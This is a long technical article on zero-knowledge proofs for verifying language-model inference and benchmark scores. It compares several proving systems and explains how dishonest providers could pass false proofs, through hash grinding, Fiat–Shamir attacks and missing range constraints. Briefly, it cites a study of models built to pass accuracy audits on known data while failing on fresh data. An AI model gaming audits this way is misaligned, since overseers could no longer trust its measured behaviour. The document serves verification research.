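The assumed speedup is also doubtful. In Wang's test, a consumer graphics card was at most twice as fast as a 32-thread processor at these operations, and it was slower for the smallest inputs. The 30-fold figure comes from another group's comparison of a data-centre graphics processor with a single CPU thread. Wang acknowledges that the real gain would be much smaller and describes the projection as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Without a graphics processor, the same quadratic scaling gives about five and a half hours to prove GPT-2's 12 blocks one after another.

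The small neural network in each block reportedly takes 6.3 seconds to prove at every width from 64 to 768. Wang says this is because the grid always has 2¹⁷ rows, and narrower models leave some of them empty. But at width 768 this network has 4.7 million weights, so each row would have to check 36 products for a single token. An appendix lists a grid of only 2¹⁴ rows for the same width, which would mean 288 products per row. Wang calls the packing of the grid an implementation detail and plans to release the code with the conference proceedings. Without the code, it is hard to tell whether the 6.3-second proof covers all the multiplications.

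Wang's comparison with other systems is easy to misread because the times cover different amounts of work. NanoZK's 43 seconds are for the small neural network in one block, including setup, and its 68 seconds are the projection for one block. The times for zkLLM (15.8 seconds) and zkGPT (21.8 seconds) are for all of GPT-2's blocks. At 68 seconds per block, NanoZK would take about 14 minutes for twelve blocks, or about 2 minutes with 12 graphics processors.

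### Checking only some of the layers

Verification can also be slow in NanoZK. Wang projects about 6 minutes for GPT-2 on one thread, compared with a third of a second for zkGPT, although appendix figures from a faster machine and smaller circuits imply a much shorter time. An auditor with limited time might check only some of the layers.

Wang suggests starting with the layers that have the highest Fisher information. This quantity measures how strongly the probabilities that a model assigns to text react to small changes in its weights. For one weight, it is the average square of the slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight. A layer's score is the average over all its weights:

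I = tr(F)/n,

where tr(F) is the sum of these values and n is the number of weights in the layer. Checking the top-scoring half of the layers covers 64.7 per cent of the total sensitivity for GPT-2, 86.0 per cent for TinyLlama and 62.4 per cent for Phi-2, a model from Microsoft. Wang reports 54.3, 79.3 and 50.6 per cent for a random half. But a random half covers exactly 50 per cent on average, so the 79.3 per cent can't be an average over many random selections.

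These percentages are not probabilities of catching a dishonest provider. Wang validated the scores by adding random noise to weights, and found that noise in high-scoring layers hurt GPT-2's predictions most. But a dishonest provider wouldn't choose a layer at random, because it has the weights and can calculate the same scores to find a layer that the auditor will skip, then falsify that one.

An unpredictable selection is safer. If the auditor checks k of L layers at random, a single false layer gets caught with probability k/L, and r independent audits catch it with probability

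1 − (1 − k/L)^r.

If each audit checks a random half of the layers, a false layer goes undetected through one audit half the time and through ten audits about once in a thousand. Wang's bound for checking every layer was about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. Random audits mainly deter providers that take shortcuts throughout the computation. A provider that wants to change one answer can falsify only the last block's output, which determines the scores, and prove every other step honestly.

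The auditor must also choose the layers after the provider has committed to all the intermediate tables. Wang recommends deriving the choice from a hash of these commitments, as in Fiat–Shamir, but this again allows repeated attempts. Each commitment contains a random number r, so the provider can change r to get a new hash and a new selection. If the auditor checks half the layers, the provider needs two attempts on average to get a selection that misses its false layer. A live auditor, or a source of randomness that the provider can't influence, would prevent this. Wang also assumes that the provider makes all the proofs before it learns the selection, so the method saves work only for the auditor.

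### How much of DeepSeek-V3 has a proof

DeepSeek-V3 is an open mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), Yunxiao Wang presents ZK-DeepSeek as a "fully SNARK-verifiable" version of DeepSeek-V3.

The system uses recursive proofs, which are proofs that the prover has checked other proofs. The prover splits a large calculation into segments, proves each one, and then merges the proofs in pairs until one is left. Every proof is 32 to 36 kB and takes about a third of a second to verify, whether it covers one segment or a whole component. In principle, a proof for the entire model would be no larger.

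Wang timed eight components on an input of 24 tokens, using a desktop processor:

| Component | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,823 s |
| Normalisation before attention | 9,941 s |
| Normalisation of queries | 4,970 s |
| Rotary position embedding of queries | 19,275 s |
| Softmax | 39,456 s |
| Sigmoid function for scoring experts | 2,874 s |
| Selection of experts | 2,447 s |
| One matrix multiplication | 204,138 s |

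Together they took 80 hours. The matrix in the last row has 7,168 × 512 entries, or about 3.7 million, which is one in 183,000 of the model's 671 billion parameters. Wang converted the whole model to integers, which increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB, and wrote software that runs it on a consumer graphics card by loading one layer at a time. But the published results include no proof of a complete layer, let alone a complete forward pass.

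Proofs about the weights took 95 per cent of the time for the matrix multiplication. There were 64 of them, averaging 3,046 seconds each. Wang says the prover can reuse them for later inputs, which would cut the time for this multiplication from 57 hours to about two and a half. Making them for the whole model at the same rate would take the same computer about 1,100 years. Wang expects a version for graphics processors to be several orders of magnitude faster, but with a thousandfold speedup this step would still take about a year.

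Reusing the weight proofs also seems to conflict with how the proof works. The prover compresses each matrix with powers of a random number z, which reduces the number of constraints for this multiplication from about 88 million to about 4 million. With z = 10, for example, an output row of 19 and 22 becomes 19 + 22 × 10 = 239. A prover that knew z in advance could replace the row with 29 and 21, which also gives 239, so it must fix its outputs before it learns z. But the prover has already compressed the weights in the weight proofs with a particular z. A new z would require new weight proofs, and keeping the old one would let the prover cheat this way. Wang's description of the method doesn't resolve this conflict.

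### zkPyTorch and the 42-hour answer

The software company Polyhedra makes a compiler called zkPyTorch, which is unrelated to ZKTorch. Polyhedra's *Scaling Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, among the models the company has verified. The zkPyTorch paper gives a proving time for Llama-3 8B of 150 seconds per token on one processor core, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. The zkPyTorch paper also gives 2.2 seconds per image for the image classifier VGG-16, which took ZKML 637 seconds.

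At 150 seconds per token, proving a 1,000-token answer would take about 42 hours. This is noze's calculation, and nobody has reported proving an answer that long with zkPyTorch. If the prover could divide the work perfectly among 32 cores, the proof would take 78 minutes.

The 42 hours could be too high or too low, depending on what "per token" means. If Polyhedra timed a proof for a single token, a proof for a whole answer could handle all the tokens in one pass and share much of the work on the weights. If the company divided the time for a long text by its number of tokens, the figure already includes that saving. The speed suggests that one proof covered many tokens, because 150 seconds for 8 billion weights leaves a processor core only a few dozen clock cycles per weight. Polyhedra describes such batch proofs for Gemma 3, but the zkPyTorch paper doesn't describe the experimental setup,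 so the length of the text is unknown.

### Attestable's speeds

In August 2026, the Israeli start-up Attestable published a much higher speed for a larger model. Three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, and it has raised $20 million, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. In its launch announcement, Attestable wrote "We solved it" about practical zero-knowledge proofs, which it said people had considered impossible.

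The company's technical post is more cautious and calls the figures "alpha results", as noze points out. They are for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor:

| Measure | Published figure |
|---|---|
| One text of 16,000 tokens | 53 tokens per second |
| Four texts of 4,000 tokens each | 77 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB |
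| Verification on a CPU | 157 to 648 milliseconds |

If the speed counts every token and includes every proving step, the longest text took about five minutes to prove. Attestable doesn't publish total proving times or the prover's memory needs. The system can handle up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model supports.

Attestable says it proves non-linear operations such as softmax in floating-point arithmetic and converts only the matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. This would bring the proved model closer to the one that providers normally run, though the two would still differ. The company describes the conversion as dynamic, which is safe in a single-pass proof only if later tokens can't change the scales used for earlier ones. It is unclear from the published description whether the method meets this condition.

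Attestable claims its system proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. That is 18 times as fast as DeepProve on GPT-2, which has one 250th as many weights. The claim would be harder to believe without the similar results Anthropic published for FlashProve in November. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses roughly 17 billion weights per token. That is about 1.9 trillion uses of a weight per second. Attestable's figure comes to about 1.6 trillion, assuming its model uses every weight for every token, so the claimed speed is plausible for this hardware.

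Attestable's proofs are smaller and quicker to verify than FlashProve's, which are 18.78 MB and take 17 seconds to verify. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens. Its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, but checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. Progress has been quick. VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

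### What outsiders can check

Attestable claims 100 bits of security and resistance to quantum computers. The company's posts didn't name the proof system or give its field, security parameters or a soundness analysis when noze examined them in August. According to Infobae, Anthropic's technical report still listed Attestable in November as having published no code.

The parameters matter because a designer can trade security for speed. In proof systems based on hash functions, the verifier typically checks the prover's data at a number of random places. Suppose each check catches a false proof half the time. A false proof then passes once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts with 100 checks, but about once in a million with 20, so a provider could get one accepted by trying repeatedly. Using 20 checks would also make proofs smaller and verification faster, so that version would look better in a table of benchmarks.

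A customer also needs a reason to trust the verifier. A program that printed "valid" for every file would be very fast, and it would give the same results as a real verifier on honest proofs. If the only verifier is a finished program from the provider, the customer must trust the provider's software instead of its server. With a full specification, an independent programmer can write another verifier and test both on false proofs.

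The prover's code can stay secret because soundness has to hold against any prover, even a malicious one. Attestable could therefore publish everything customers need to judge its proofs without releasing the software that makes its proving fast. The provider has more reason than customers to inspect the prover, since a faulty one could leak the model's weights.

FlashProve is much more open. Anthropic has released the prover, a specification and two verifiers, one in C++ for everyday use and one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean proofs show that the slower Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but this doesn't guarantee that they always will. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly.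 Outsiders can look for such mismatches. They can also rerun the speed tests if they have a suitable graphics processor, because anyone can download the Llama weights.

Yunxiao Wang has published the code and the converted model for ZK-DeepSeek. The system is much slower than Attestable's, but an outsider can check how it chooses z. A customer who wants to rely on a proof needs to know whether the system is open to outside checking before its speed matters.

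### How far each kind of figure can be trusted

A measured total, such as DeepProve's for a 512-token text, includes the work of joining the parts and shows that the whole computation fits in memory. It can be used to budget for similar texts on similar hardware.

Adding up measured parts is less reliable, as NanoZK's results show. At width 128, attention and the small neural network took a total of 99 seconds when run separately, close to the 94 seconds for a full block. At width 64, the parts took a total of 28 seconds, but the full block took 39.5. At width 256, each part ran separately, but the full block ran out of memory. ZK-DeepSeek's 80 hours can't be used as an estimate for even one layer, because they leave out most of the layer's matrix multiplications. The results show that the prover can handle several unusual operations of a modern model, but they give little indication of what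 a complete proof would require.

Scaling estimates can be wrong even for a doubling in width. Under Zhaohui Wang's quadratic rule, attention at width 256 should take four times as long as at width 128. It took only twice as long on the main test machine, but roughly four times as long on the faster machine in the appendix. Cao and colleagues put the overhead of proving at about 1,000 times the original computation, but noze notes that the two times they give, 0.008 seconds to run a small network and 0.6 seconds to prove it, differ by a factor of 75. Such estimates are useful for deciding what to build or test next, but a buyer shouldn't treat them as performance figures.

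Attestable's speed is good evidence that the company has a fast program, especially now that FlashProve has reached a similar rate in public, but it is not evidence that a false proof would fail verification. A buyer who accepted Attestable's proofs because of the published figures would still be taking the company's word that false proofs fail, even though the proofs are supposed to remove the need to trust the company.

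## An experiment in proving benchmark scores

Every proof described so far covers one answer or one forward pass, but a benchmark score is a claim about hundreds or thousands of answers from the same model. In 2024, South and colleagues worked out how to prove such a claim and tried their method on eight kinds of model, from linear regression to a small transformer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their system as preliminary work on audits that outsiders can verify. Their work on language models was very preliminary, since they proved outputs of nanoGPT on a sample of programming problems but published no score for it.

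### From a model file to an attestation

The provider compiles the model, chooses a test dataset, proves the model's answer to each question, and packages the proofs. The compiler is EZKL, which Ganescu and Passerat-Palmbach also used for their nanoGPT proofs. Two of the paper's eight authors work for the company that develops EZKL.

Compiling starts from a model in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. ONNX has more than 100 operations, but EZKL's *Honey I SNARKED the GPT* explains that another program first reduces them to about 20. EZKL needs equations for only those 20, and one of them covers matrix multiplication and most other linear steps. The setup produces a large proving key, which the provider uses for every proof, and a small verification key for everyone else.

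The equations also compute a hash of the weights, H(W), which becomes part of every proof. The provider has to turn this on. By default, weights in EZKL are private, and according to *Visibility*, a page of EZKL's documentation, the prover can then choose them freely. The page's example is a model that calculates cx + y, where c is the only weight. If c is 3, x = 2 and y = 1 give 7. A provider that wants 9 can set c to 4 and still make a valid proof. It can't do this if it has published the hash of 3 and every proof must contain the same hash. EZKL's early nanoGPT proofs showed that the software could handle a transformer, but their weights and inputs were private, so a prover could have used almost any weights.

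A plain hash hides the weights only from people who can't guess them. Anyone who suspects that a "private" model is an open one under a new name can compile the open model with the same settings and compare the hashes.

Next, the provider runs the model on the test questions without cryptography and converts the inputs and outputs to integers. The converted outputs can differ from the originals by a few per cent, so the attestation is for the integer model's score. South and colleagues recommend checking this score and adjusting the precision before starting the slow process of proving. A provider that tries several settings and keeps the one that does best on the test questions could slightly inflate the attested score.

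The dataset can be private too. EZKL gives the example of a medical researcher who proves a model's benchmark results on patient data that reviewers never see. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could publish only the hash of a test set, to keep developers from training on the questions. But a provider that keeps its weights private needs the questions to make its proofs, so the questions are secret from that provider only until the first test.

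For each question x and output y, the provider then makes a proof that contains y and H(W). Many machines can make these proofs in parallel, even for successive tokens of one answer, because the provider has already generated the whole text.

### What the attestation reveals

South and colleagues describe three ways to package the finished proofs:

| Package | What the public learns | Additional work |
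|---|---|---|
| All the proofs in one compressed file | Every output, and any score calculated from the outputs | None |
| One proof that all the others are valid, with a list of outputs | The same | Proving that each proof passes verification |
| One proof of the score alone | The score | The same, plus proving the scoring |

The compressed file is the simplest. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, it takes up less than 100 MB, including a proof for every test image. Readers can also use the individual outputs to calculate things the provider didn't report, such as whether a face-recognition system with high overall accuracy does much better on white and male faces. This benefits the public, but a provider may see it as a reason not to publish. A competitor could also use the outputs to train an imitation, though a test set provides relatively little training material.

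Combining the proofs without hiding the outputs is mainly useful on a blockchain, where storing and checking many separate proofs is expensive. A score-only proof protects the outputs, but someone has to check the scoring code, and the provider needs new code for each type of benchmark. Score-only proofs also let the provider choose which results to reveal. For example, a provider could prove the overall accuracy of its face-recognition system and leave out the accuracy for each group.

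### What the proofs required

These are the results for the five neural networks, each for a single proof:

| Model | Parameters | Constraints | Proving | Verifying | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 kB | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 kB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 kB | 4.1 GB |
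| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 2.0 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Proving one nanoGPT token took 46 minutes. South and colleagues found that the biggest obstacle was the size of the proving key, because the prover has to hold it in memory. At 16 bits each, nanoGPT's weights would take up half a megabyte, but its proving key takes up 219 GB. They began on a 10-core Intel machine with a terabyte of memory and did the final runs on similar cloud hardware.

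They say that proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints, which the software rounds up to a power of two. Their nanoGPT result doesn't fit this well. The LSTM and the image decoder both took about 70 microseconds per constraint. At that rate, nanoGPT would have taken 11 minutes, or 19 with the rounding. Its key was also larger than expected, at 23 kB per constraint compared with about 8 kB for the LSTM and the decoder. Estimates for larger transformers would therefore have been far too low if they were based on the smaller networks.

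An appendix describes the growth as sublinear and concludes that splitting a model into parts would reduce the total work. But if growth were sublinear, several small proofs would take more work than one large proof. The measured times are a better argument for splitting, because they grow faster than the number of constraints.

Other proofs with the same software were faster. EZKL's blog post reports 1,828 seconds (about 30 minutes) for a nanoGPT of the same size, with 16 million constraints, and 5,169 seconds (about 86 minutes) for one with a million parameters. The difference could be due to that computer's 24 cores, or to the statement being proved, which didn't include a hash of the weights. Ganescu and Passerat-Palmbach needed 5 minutes for a model with 200,000 parameters. The 46 minutes are therefore a result for one configuration in 2024, not a limit of EZKL.

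### The cost of a code benchmark

South and colleagues took their sample from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For each problem, the model writes a short Python function, and a program runs tests on it. If each answer has 100 tokens and each token needs its own proof, the whole benchmark needs 16,400 proofs. At 2,781 seconds per proof, one machine would take about 528 days.

With 164 machines, the job would take a little over three days, but every machine would need enough memory for the 219 GB key. A single proof is compact, but the proofs in the full attestation would fill about 11 GB, and checking them one after another would take 12 hours.

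Proving each answer in a single pass, as later systems do, would cut the work to 164 proofs and about five days, if each problem and its answer fit in nanoGPT's context. Most of the 528 days therefore come from making a separate proof for every token.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a proving time of 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2, which has about 500 times as many parameters as nanoGPT. At that rate, 16,400 tokens take 1 hour and 49 minutes. A single-pass proof has to cover the problem as well as the answer, however, and with 150-token problems the total rises to about four and a half hours. The published rate is an average for a 512-token text. If shorter texts take as long to prove as a 512-token one, the benchmark takes more than nine hours. The GPT-2 and nanoGPT measurements used different processors, and none of these totals includes running the tests on the generated code.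 If the score is an average over ten attempts per problem, the proofs take ten times as long.

Unlike customer requests, a benchmark's questions are all available at the start, so they can be proved together. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a way to put several requests into one long text, with a mask that stops each request from influencing the others. For TinyLlama, proving one short request took 99 seconds, and proving twelve together took 182, or about 15 seconds each. Most of the work depends on the weights, so each additional question adds little time. However, these proofs covered only the first and last pieces of the computation and two chosen at random, and the random choice was the same for all twelve requests.

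### Answers that need a grader

Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks are the easiest to prove, because the model's answer can be a single token and the scoring program only has to compare it with the correct letter. South and colleagues name MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, as a straightforward case.

A HumanEval score is harder to prove because it depends on what the generated code does. If the provider publishes the code together with its proofs, readers can run the tests themselves. To keep the code secret, the provider would have to prove that it joined the tokens in the right order, ran the resulting program and got the reported test results. South and colleagues did not attempt this. A zkVM, which Wang and colleagues use to prove the output of an agent's tools, could in principle prove these steps.

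*Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes zk-nlp-scoring, a program that uses BLEU, ROUGE and F1 to measure how much a text overlaps with a reference answer. It calculates these scores inside a STARK, a type of proof based on hash functions. The verifier learns the score but not the texts. Proving the scoring alone isn't enough, because a vendor could submit the reference answers as its model's output and get a perfect score. The scoring proof has to use the same texts as the proofs of the model's answers. EZKL can link proofs this way by putting a hash of the output in one proof and requiring the same hash in the next.

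Many open-ended tasks have no reference answer, and developers often use another language model to grade the outputs. A hidden-output attestation would then also need a proof of the grader's computation, with a commitment to its weights and instructions. If the grader is much larger than the model under test, proving the grader's computation would take most of the proving time.

### Predict, then prove

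A provider can send an answer before it finishes the proof, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". The provider answers at normal speed, records the input, the output and the hash of the weights, and makes the proof seconds, minutes or more later. They recommend this for services that need a reliable record, such as hospitals that are allowed to use only an approved model. Where a false answer could do immediate harm, the customer should wait for the proof.

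A simulated service in *Seal, Then Sample* answered twelve requests to TinyLlama in three groups. Answering took 10 to 102 seconds per group, and proving each group then took another 109 to 140 seconds. One altered answer in the last group made the verifier reject the whole group.

Proving later doesn't reduce the total work, and a provider with millions of customers would fall further behind every day. South and colleagues therefore suggest proving only the answers that someone challenges. A customer can challenge an answer that looks suspicious or choose answers at random.

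### How many challenges are enough

Suppose that a provider uses a cheaper model for a share p of its answers. As with repeated audits of randomly chosen layers, n independent challenges all hit honest answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the provider at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, (0.99)³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so the provider gets caught with a probability of 95 per cent. The number of challenges needed for 95 per cent is roughly 3/p:

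| Share of false answers | Challenges for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 challenges are as effective for a service with a billion answers as for one with a million. At Wang and colleagues' rate for GPT-2, proving 300 texts of 200 tokens each would take less than seven hours. Proving the same texts with one nanoGPT proof per token would take more than five years.

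If the pool of answers is small and the auditor never picks the same one twice, the chance of finding a false answer is slightly higher than the simple formula gives. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a computation with 1,000 pieces, 100 of them false. Checking ten pieces finds at least one false piece about 65 per cent of the time, and the simple formula gives the same rounded figure.

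*SciCheck* (2026) tests the same arithmetic by experiment, for training runs instead of answers. A simulated cheat skipped part of the training, and a verifier reran ten randomly chosen segments. When the cheat had skipped half the segments, no run passed. When it had skipped a tenth, the formula predicts that at most 35 per cent would pass, and between 31 and 49 per cent did. In the worst case, 22 of 45 runs passed, 21 of them because the ten draws missed every skipped segment, so the excess seems to be due to chance in a small experiment.

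The formula assumes that a challenge always exposes a false answer. This is reasonable for an exact integer proof, but checks that allow for floating-point errors miss many false answers. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, consider a check that detects only 1 per cent of them. If a tenth of all answers are false, each challenge has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 challenges instead of 29. Their system runs its checks in protected hardware and doesn't use zk-SNARKs, but the same calculation applies to both.

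If only one of a million answers is false, 300 random challenges have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, so a customer who depends on a particular answer should challenge that answer.

### What the formula takes for granted

The provider must commit to its answer before it learns of the challenge. Otherwise it could run the advertised model after the challenge, prove that output, and claim it had sent that output originally. A signature on every answer would prevent this and protect an honest provider from customers who invent answers. Guo and colleagues go further and have the server send a commitment to the model's scores with every reply.

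The provider must also be unable to predict which answers someone will challenge. Guo and colleagues' auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and reveals its identity only after it has the reply. An auditor that always used the same account, or sent well-known benchmark questions, would be easy to recognise, and the provider could reserve the good model for it. The random choice also should not come from a hash of the provider's own data, because the provider could then try repeatedly for a favourable result, as it can with NanoZK's selection of layers. *Seal, Then Sample* reports a time of only 12.5 milliseconds per attempt in a test with GPT-2. The paper therefore requires an outside service to register exactly one version of each computation before anyone draws the random number, and to treat retries as part of the original request.

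Refusals have to count as failures. Otherwise, a provider could prove its honest answers and decline the rest, and it would not be caught, however many challenges it received.

This rule is hard on honest providers if they serve a floating-point model and prove an integer version of it. South and colleagues allow for differences "within accuracy bounds", but two tokens either match or don't. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the integer and floating-point versions of TinyLlama gave the highest probability to the same next token at only about 85 per cent of 334,705 positions in Wikipedia text. They may agree more often on text the model generated, but a long answer would still probably contain a token the integer version wouldn't have produced. The simplest solution is to serve the integer model. Even if only one honest answer in a thousand has no valid proof, a provider that faces 300 challenges has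 a 26 per cent chance of failing at least one. An auditor would then have to judge the provider by its failure rate instead of a single failure.

South and colleagues expect providers to bear the cost where the law requires audits. In other cases, they suggest that customers pay for their challenges and receive a reward when the provider fails one, so customers of an honest provider never get their money back. They set the reward at c/p, where c is the cost of a challenge and p is the probability of an audit, but for customers to break even, p has to be the share of challenges that the provider fails. If a challenge costs $2 and the provider fails one in a hundred, customers spend $200 on average to find a failure, so the reward has to be $200.

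### Audits with questions chosen later

South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is only as useful as the evaluation it covers, and that a provider could train a model to do well on one benchmark, then serve that same model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built models that passed an accuracy audit by scoring over 99 per cent on known test data but scored less than 30 per cent on fresh data.

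*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the order of the steps. The auditor decides what to measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The developer then proves the model's loss on these texts. The loss is the sum of −log P over all the tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If P is 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the loss, and if P is 0.9, it adds 0.11. The auditor accepts the model if the total falls within a range set in advance.

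Loss is much easier to prove than a HumanEval score. The auditor supplies the complete text, so the model doesn't generate anything and nobody has to grade an answer. The auditor can measure other properties by changing the texts or the final formula. The difference in loss between texts about two groups of people measures fairness. An unusually low loss on one document suggests that the model memorised it, and a low loss on refusals of harmful requests is evidence of safety training. These measures are indirect, since a model can assign a high probability to a refusal in a test and still write something harmful when generating its own text.

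For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues give proving times on an A100 graphics processor of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. At that rate, an audit of the 13-billion-parameter model on 100 texts would take under four hours. But the times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models. They have not reported a complete proof of a real model's loss, so these figures are estimates, and similar estimates proved unreliable for other systems.

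Other projects prove a narrower claim. *LatentAudit* (2026) covers systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. It compares a list of numbers from inside the model with one that represents the documents, and treats the answer as faithful if the distance between them is below a threshold. A halo2 proof, the kind that EZKL also produces, shows that the provider calculated this distance correctly. The proof is small because it leaves out the model's own computation, so it doesn't show that the numbers came from the model. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) proves fairness tests on randomly generated inputs, but only for small synthetic networks without attention. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs benchmarks in secure hardware instead of proving them.

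## Attacks and bugs that let false proofs pass

Attested scores and random challenges are only useful if false proofs fail verification. Soundness theorems for non-interactive proofs guarantee this for an idealised hash function, and only for the equations the programmers wrote. In 2025, researchers showed that a standard protocol can fail with real hash functions, and reviewers of deployed software have found many missing equations.

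### A computation that predicts its own test

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attack a widely used type of protocol based on GKR, the layer-by-layer method that zkGPT also builds on. Once Fiat–Shamir makes the protocol non-interactive, a prover can get a false statement accepted for specially built computations, whichever hash function is used. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on artificial protocols.

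In GKR, the verifier checks the claimed output at one random point. With Fiat–Shamir, that point is a hash of what the prover has sent so far, including the commitment to its secret inputs. A hash function is itself a program, so the computation being proved can contain a copy of it. The computation can then compute the point the verifier will use and produce an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at that point.

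Suppose the output consists of two numbers, a and b, and the prover falsely claims that both are zero. The multilinear extension of the output is (1 − r)a + rb. If the computation predicts that r will be 4, it can output 4 and 3, because −3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 0. The claimed zeros also give 0, so the verifier can't detect the difference. The prover can do the rest of the proof honestly because it ran the computation correctly and misstated only the output. A live verifier would prevent this by picking r at random after the prover had committed. The random-oracle theorems don't cover the attack because a random oracle isn't a program, so no computation can contain a copy of it.

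The attacker needs to choose the computation, which must be complex enough to calculate both the commitment and the hash. Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to rewrite any computation so that it gives the same results but allows false proofs. Someone therefore has to inspect the circuit itself, because testing it on many inputs can't show that it is safe.

A provider has much less freedom with a fixed transformer. Its operations are public, their order is fixed, and none of them is a hash function. The provider does choose the weights, and a transformer with unusual weights can perform many kinds of calculation. But for this attack to work, the weights would have to make the model compute a commitment to those same weights and then the hash, all within a fixed number of layers. No such attack on a transformer is known. The risk is greater if the provider supplies the circuit, or if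 the proof hides the architecture, as Song's system aims to do. Customers would then need some other assurance that the circuit contains only ordinary model operations.

One repair is to use a hash that takes more sequential steps than any permitted circuit can perform, so that no permitted circuit can contain it. Another is to choose the hash only after the circuit is fixed. This second repair blocks the simplest version of the attack, but Khovratovich and colleagues describe other versions in which the circuit doesn't depend on the hash, though these are less practical or need further assumptions.

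The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the attack will lead to practical breaks. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he calls the situations in which it works "highly contrived", but adds that the result rules out general security proofs. A security argument for a language-model prover now has to cover the circuit as well as the protocol.

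### Values that nobody checks

Ordinary programming mistakes are a more immediate danger. In the survey *SoK* (2024), Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK software from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers, covering 2018 to 2024:

| Where the bug was | Number | Could let a false statement pass |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit (the equations for a particular computation) | 99 | 94 |
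| Proof system | 23 | 17 |
| Software that uses the proofs | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler | 6 | 2 |

Of the 99 circuit bugs, 95 were missing or insufficient constraints. The most common cause, with 34 cases, was a mistake in translating ordinary program logic into equations. In another 25 cases, the program did not restrict an input, sometimes because the programmer expected another part of the software to do so. In 14 cases, the program assigned a value without any equation to check it.

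These counts cover reported bugs, mostly in blockchain software, so they don't measure how likely a given prover is to have a bug. Reviewers of a language-model prover can still use them to decide where to look first.

Rounding provides a good example, because a model needs so much of it. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, describe the check that EZKL and ZKML use when they divide a number v by a constant B. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, which must satisfy

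v = qB + r, with r between 0 and B − 1.

For v = 37 and B = 8, rounding down gives the honest values q = 4 and r = 5. If the programmer forgets the range check on r, a dishonest prover working in the field of 101 elements can choose q = 90 and r = 24, because 90 × 8 + 24 = 744, which is 37 modulo 101. It can choose any q and calculate an r that fits. If the check is missing shortly before the model computes its final scores, the provider may be able to produce almost any token it likes, with a valid proof.

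Restoring the check on r isn't enough. The prover can still use q = 93 and r = 0, since 93 × 8 is also 744. The quotient needs a range check too. If q must be between 0 and 11, qB + r is at most 95 and can't wrap around, so only the honest answer remains. Testing the circuit with an honest prover won't reveal that either check is missing, because honest proofs pass with or without the checks.

### Four years with a missing constraint

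From May 2022 to June 2026, the cryptocurrency Zcash had a bug that could let false proofs pass. Its Orchard system uses proofs to hide who pays whom. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), a routine for multiplying a point on an elliptic curve copied the point into its working table, but no equation required the copy to match the original. A dishonest prover could substitute another point and spend the same money repeatedly. The security researcher Taylor Hornby found the bug during an audit. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, he wrote a complete exploit with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8 and ran it on a private test network.

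The routine belongs to a library for halo2, the proof system that EZKL also uses. A forward pass doesn't multiply curve points, and the advisory lists no language-model prover among the affected software. But it tells other projects that use the library to check their own circuits for the same mistake.

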